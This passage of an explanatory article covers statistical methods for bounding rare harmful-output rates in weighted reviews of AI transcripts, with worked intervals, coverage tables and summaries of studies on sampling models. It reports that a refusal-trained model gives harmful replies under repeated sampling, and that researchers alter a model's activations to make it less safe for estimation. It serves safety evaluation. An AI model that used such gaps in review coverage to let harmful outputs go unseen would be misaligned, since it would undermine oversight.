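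A two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from the lowest to the highest rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as extreme as the one observed. It guarantees at least 95% coverage for a random sample in which every transcript has the same weight. A stratified review has two such samples. One way to combine them is to calculate a 97.5% interval for each group and add the limits. Each interval misses its group's true rate at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined interval misses the overall rate at most 5% of the time.

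With 50 harmful transcripts among 1,000 flagged ones, the interval for the number of harmful transcripts in the flagged group is about 357 to 677. With none among 1,000 unflagged ones, the interval for the unflagged group is 0 to about 4,330. Together they give a harm rate between 0.036% and 0.50%. This interval is much wider than 0.037% to 0.063%, but it contains the true rate.

A developer who needs only an upper limit can get a slightly tighter one. Allowing a 4% chance of error for the unflagged group and 1% for the flagged group gives a limit of about 0.39%, still more than five times the true rate.

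*The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (Jaworski and Zieliński, 2019) treats the two groups together, averaging the coverage over all combinations of group rates that give the same overall rate. In its example, with 20 observations from one group and 30 from the other, the interval was 10% shorter than the one from the standard version of the method. But keeping the average coverage at 95% for every overall rate required adding a random number to the calculation, so two analysts with identical data could report different limits.

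An overall harmful rate of 0.0698% is compatible with any rate from zero to 6.98% among flagged transcripts, and the method averages coverage over all of these possibilities with equal weight. Average coverage could therefore be adequate even if coverage is too low for the actual month, in which 5% of flagged transcripts are harmful.

### Other ways to build the interval

For a plain random sample, the *Wilson interval* is a common alternative to Clopper-Pearson. It contains every true rate that would make the observed rate unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. The interval therefore has a positive width even when reviewers find no harmful outputs.

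Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova compared these methods on simulated test results for language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). They drew each model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 1, then generated results for 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one came close to 95%, while Clopper-Pearson was wider than necessary. Few of the simulated models had a true accuracy near 0 or 1, so the usual interval should do worse when harm is rare.

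*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) recommends the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval when coverage must be guaranteed and the Wilson interval otherwise, although Wilson's coverage can be far from the nominal level when few finds are expected. In a uniform sample of 2,000 from the invented month, Wilson covers the true rate about 95% of the time and Clopper-Pearson about 99%.

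Neither method applies directly to a weighted sample. A common workaround is to treat the weighted estimate as if it came from a plain random sample of some effective size, but the interval depends heavily on how that size is chosen. One approach divides the variance of a single random label by the estimated variance of the harm rate. If reviewers find no unflagged harm, this gives an effective size of about 117,000 from only 2,000 labels, and the resulting Wilson interval of 0.039% to 0.065% still misses the true rate. Kish's formula uses only the weights and gives 1,020. The interval then runs from 0.005% to 0.47% and covers the true rate, but it makes almost no use of what the flagged sample reveals, since its lower limit corresponds to only 53 harmful transcripts when reviewers have already found 50.

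The *bootstrap* replaces the normal approximation with simulation. The analyst draws thousands of new samples from the original sample, with replacement, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of their estimates. Dobi and colleagues bootstrap each day's draws at Pinterest because the draws have very uneven weights. The method can capture skewness, and its lower limit for a harm rate can't be negative. But if the original sample contains no harmful unflagged transcript, the new samples won't either. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 new samples per dataset and still found poor coverage when the original samples were small.

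Webber's preferred method is Bayesian. It starts with a weak assumption, equivalent to having seen half a harmful and half a harmless transcript in each group, and updates it with the labels. A computer then draws thousands of plausible totals for each group and adds them across groups. The middle 95% of these sums forms the interval. In the legal simulations, the method's average coverage was 95%. The table compares five methods on the invented month's review, assuming that reviewers find 50 harmful transcripts among those flagged.

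| Method | Interval with no unflagged finds | Interval with one unflagged find | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 0.037% to 0.063% | −0.045% to 0.343% | 31% |
| Bootstrap | 0.037% to 0.064% | 0.040% to 0.36% | Under 40% |
| Wilson with Kish's effective sample size | 0.005% to 0.47% | 0.035% to 0.64% | 98% |
| Exact limits by group | 0.036% to 0.50% | 0.037% to 0.70% | Over 99% |
| Webber's Bayesian method | 0.043% to 0.30% | 0.060% to 0.51% | 97% |

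The Bayesian interval is the narrowest of the three that work, but its upper limit depends heavily on the starting assumption. If that assumption were equivalent to having already seen one harmful and one harmless transcript per group, the upper limit when reviewers find no harmful unflagged transcripts would be 0.41% instead of 0.30%. Webber recommends an exact method for anyone who needs guaranteed coverage.

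### Limits for arbitrary weights

Exact limits by group require every transcript in a group to have the same weight. If each transcript's selection probability depends on a continuous risk score, no such groups exist. The simplest solution is to sort the scores into a few levels before selection and give every transcript in a level the same chance of being selected.

Otherwise, the developer can use a bound that holds for any sample size and any weights. *Hoeffding's inequality* needs only the smallest and largest values that one draw can contribute. Suppose the software makes 2,000 draws with replacement, half from each group on average. A harmful unflagged draw then contributes 1.98 to the average that estimates the harm rate, and a harmless draw contributes zero. The 95% margin of error is

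1.98 × √[ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 2,000)] ≈ 0.060,

or 6 percentage points, about 86 times the true rate. The bound has to allow for populations in which the largest contribution is common, so it can't take advantage of harm being rare.

*Empirical-Bernstein* bounds use the variation in the sample and add an allowance for variation the sample missed. When reviewers find 50 harmful transcripts among the flagged ones and none among the unflagged, a standard version gives an upper limit of about 1.1%. This is lower than the Hoeffding limit but twice the limit from the exact method. Shekhar and colleagues derived both Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein bounds for weighted auditing without replacement. Their betting method gave narrower intervals in experiments, but it has no simple formula, so a computer has to test a grid of candidate rates.

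### Dividing the reviews between the groups

Reading more unflagged transcripts lowers the exact upper limit, but reviewers then catch less harm. The table shows four ways to divide 2,000 reviews between flagged and unflagged transcripts. The last column assumes that 5% of the flagged transcripts reviewed are harmful and that reviewers find no harm in the unflagged ones.

| Flagged and unflagged reviews | Harmful transcripts found, on average | Chance of no unflagged finds | Coverage of the usual interval | Exact interval |
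|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 and 200 | 90 | 96% | 6% | 0.039% to 2.2% |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 50 | 82% | 31% | 0.036% to 0.50% |
| 400 and 1,600 | 20 | 73% | 66% | 0.029% to 0.35% |
| 100 and 1,900 | 5 | 68% | 82% | 0.014% to 0.35% |

Beyond 1,600 unflagged reviews, the upper limit stops improving because the estimate for the flagged group becomes too uncertain. Webber reached a similar conclusion for recall. In his simulations, giving 20% of the reviews to retrieved documents and 80% to the rest produced intervals close to the narrowest possible, whether the search was good or bad. He warns that this division makes precision harder to estimate.

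The usual interval's coverage improves down the table partly because fewer flagged reviews widen the flagged group's margin of error. The wider interval includes the true rate more often, even though reviewers still usually miss the unflagged harm.

The developer also needs to decide how narrow the interval must be to be useful. In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2021) argue for setting the margin of error relative to the rate. A margin of 0.05 percentage points, for example, is over 70% of the invented month's harm rate. Estimating the rate to within half its value would take about 22,000 uniform labels by the usual formula. Weighting flagged transcripts 16 times as heavily as unflagged ones would reduce this to about 8,300, but a sample chosen only to meet a standard-error target would be too small, because about a quarter of the time it would contain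 no harmful unflagged transcripts.

Pooling several months helps if the developer is willing to report a longer-term rate. Reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged transcripts a month for a year would find 2.4 harmful ones on average, if every month were like the invented one. If they found two, an exact 95% interval for the unflagged harm rate would run from about 0.002% to 0.06%. That interval would be for the year as a whole, though, and could hide a month with a higher rate.

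### Sampling the model instead of the log

Researchers who study rare harmful outputs can also ask a model the same question thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer to each, and at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request.

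To estimate such probabilities with fewer replies, they used *importance sampling*, which works much like prioritised review. They altered the model's internal activations to make a less safe version, generated replies from that version, and had a classifier judge them. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would give a harmful reply.

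As with transcripts, the estimate is unbiased only if every possible harmful reply has some chance of appearing. Angell and colleagues can ensure this by mixing in the original model's probabilities at each step, much as a review can give unflagged transcripts a minimum chance of selection. They report that they matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and estimated probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. An ordinary sample of that size would have only about a 5% chance of including any harmful replies.

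The comparison is less informative for the rarest harms. The brute-force estimates used 10,000 replies per request, so at a true probability of 1 in 10,000 they would be zero 37% of the time. The method can also fail in the same way as a weighted review. If the altered model rarely produces one kind of harmful reply, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on the probability of harm instead of estimating it. In one test, they allowed only 1,000 generated tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for about a dozen replies. None of the replies was harmful, so the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of harm ran from 0 to 26%.

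They then searched for harmful replies directly. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a complete reply. Adding up the probabilities of the different harmful replies found gives a lower limit on the total probability of harm. If the judge is right, this limit holds whatever the search missed. For a small Llama model, the limit reached about 6 in 10 million, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was 0 to 4.9%. In several tests the judge was only a short list of banned words, so a reviewer might have disagreed with it.

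A developer could apply either method to prompts drawn from a real log to estimate how the model tends to behave on them, though not what it wrote that month. This would help if each unflagged prompt had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a harmful reply, because repeated sampling could measure that chance on any prompt. But if 1 prompt in 5,000 nearly always led to harm and the rest never did, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would miss all the dangerous ones 82% of the time.
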